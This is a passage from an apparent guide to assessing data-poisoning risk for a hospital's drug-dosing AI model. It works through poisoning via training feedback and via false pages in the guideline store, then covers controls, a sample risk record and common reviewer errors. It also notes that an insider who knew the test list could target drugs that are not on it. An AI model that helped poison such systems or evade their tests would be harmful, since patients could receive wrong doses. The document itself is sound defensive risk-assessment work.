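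This reversal depends on comparing the shared model with a single store. If each of the 50 stores has a 5 percent chance of a successful attack, together they account for 50 × 0.28 = 14 a year, and the retrieval route still ranks first for the group as a whole. The training route ranks first only if 5 percent is the chance that an attacker gets into any of the 50 stores, perhaps because only one of the hospitals has someone who wants to attack it.

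The shared model also concentrates the harm, because one successful attack would reach all 50 hospitals at once, as in the earlier example of 100. No hospital would see this in its own assessment, where the training figure stays at 0.081, so the supplier or a national regulator has to assess the group.

Sharing a model can also speed up detection. Suppose staff report one in 100 of the wrong answers they disregard, and the supplier investigates a drug after ten reports. One hospital would need about 370 days to produce ten reports, while 50 hospitals pooling their reports would need about a week. If the supplier then stopped the fault at once, the number of wrong answers acted on would fall from 4,050 to about 110.

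### Choosing controls

For the single hospital, the two routes together lead to an expected 0.361 wrong answers acted on per year. Requiring a second pharmacist to approve every edit to the store might halve the chance of a successful attack on it, which would prevent 0.14 of these a year but would not protect the model. A perfect audit of the supplier's training data would prevent only 0.081 a year, though it would remove the worst case. Regular testing reduces the harm from both routes, so the hospital chooses that first.

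The hospital's pharmacists write questions with known answers about the 50 drugs that are most dangerous at the wrong dose, and software asks the assistant these questions every morning. The assessor allows two days for staff to notice a false page, restore the correct version and rebuild the index. A poisoned model may answer some wordings of a question correctly, so the pharmacists reword the questions every month, and the assessor allows 30 days when the model itself is poisoned.

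| | Training route | Retrieval route |
|---|---|---|
| New exposure window | 30 days | 2 days |
| Wrong answers acted on per successful attack | 9 | 0.8 |
| Expected per year | 0.009 | 0.04 |

The total falls by about 86 percent, from 0.361 to 0.049, but only if the attacker chooses one of the 50 drugs on the list. The original figures still hold for any other drug, and an insider who has seen the list would know which drugs not to target.

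### The finished record

NIST suggests that an assessment report cover the assessment's scope, its assumptions, how long it is valid, and how uncertainty affects the decision. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* adds a hazard log and a named clinical safety officer responsible for the risk-management process. English hospitals should also check whether the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*, the standard they follow when they deploy health software, has changed, since a consultation on improving it closed on 11 September 2026.

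The hospital's record could fit on one page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assessment | First assessment, 7 October 2026 |
| Scope | The assistant's model, feedback data and guideline store, and the staff who use its answers at one hospital. The supplier is to assess the risk to other hospitals. |
| Decision affected | Dose of a blood thinner |
| Ways in | False feedback from staff or the supplier's contractors; edits to the guideline store |
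| Inputs measured at this hospital | 5 questions a day, from the logs |
| Inputs based on experiments elsewhere | 60% and 80% of answers corrupted; 10% of wrong answers acted on, with a range of 5–65% |
| Inputs based on judgement | Windows of 270 and 14 days; yearly chances of 0.1% and 5% |
| Result before new controls | Training: 81 per successful attack, about 0.08 a year. Retrieval: about 6 per successful attack, about 0.3 a year. |
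| Decision | Keep the assistant in service, with daily tests on 50 drugs. Allow no training on its past answers until a pharmacist has checked them. |
| Remaining risk | About 0.05 a year for drugs on the list. No reduction for other drugs. Accepted by the medical director. |
| Owners | Guideline store: chief pharmacist. Model and supplier: head of IT. This record: clinical safety officer. |
| Next review | 7 April 2027, or sooner if the model changes, a new data source is added or anyone finds a false page |

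### Faults a reviewer should look for

Invented precision is the easiest fault to spot. The figure of 0.081 depends on a yearly chance that could be ten times too high or too low, so "between 0.01 and 1" would be fairer. NIST cautions that risk assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement". Sometimes it is better to give no number. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses expected harm to set limits on the misuse of AI, but finds the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support a quantitative threshold.

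An assessment that leaves out retraining on the assistant's own answers can miss more expected harm than it counts. In 14 days, the false page would produce 56 wrong answers. Suppose the supplier trains on the assistant's logs, and there is a one in ten chance that those answers give the model the same fault as a direct attack. This adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance on the training route and 0.405 to the expected harm, which more than doubles the original total of 0.361. The record above addresses this risk by keeping unchecked answers out of the training data.

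Some assessments give data poisoning one score for both training and deployment. An assessor who averaged the two routes would estimate that 70 percent of answers were corrupted for 142 days. With a combined yearly chance of 5.1 percent, the expected harm would be about 2.5, seven times the correct total. A single score also makes it impossible to tell whether a control on the store also protects the model.

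Finally, the reviewer should ask who is responsible for the document store. Hospitals often name someone to manage the model's supplier, while several departments add guidelines to the store and none of them checks the whole collection. The 14-day window holds only if somebody notices a false page and has the authority to remove it. If the page stays up for 270 days, a successful attack leads to 108 wrong answers being acted on, and the expected harm from the store rises from 0.28 to 5.4 a year.
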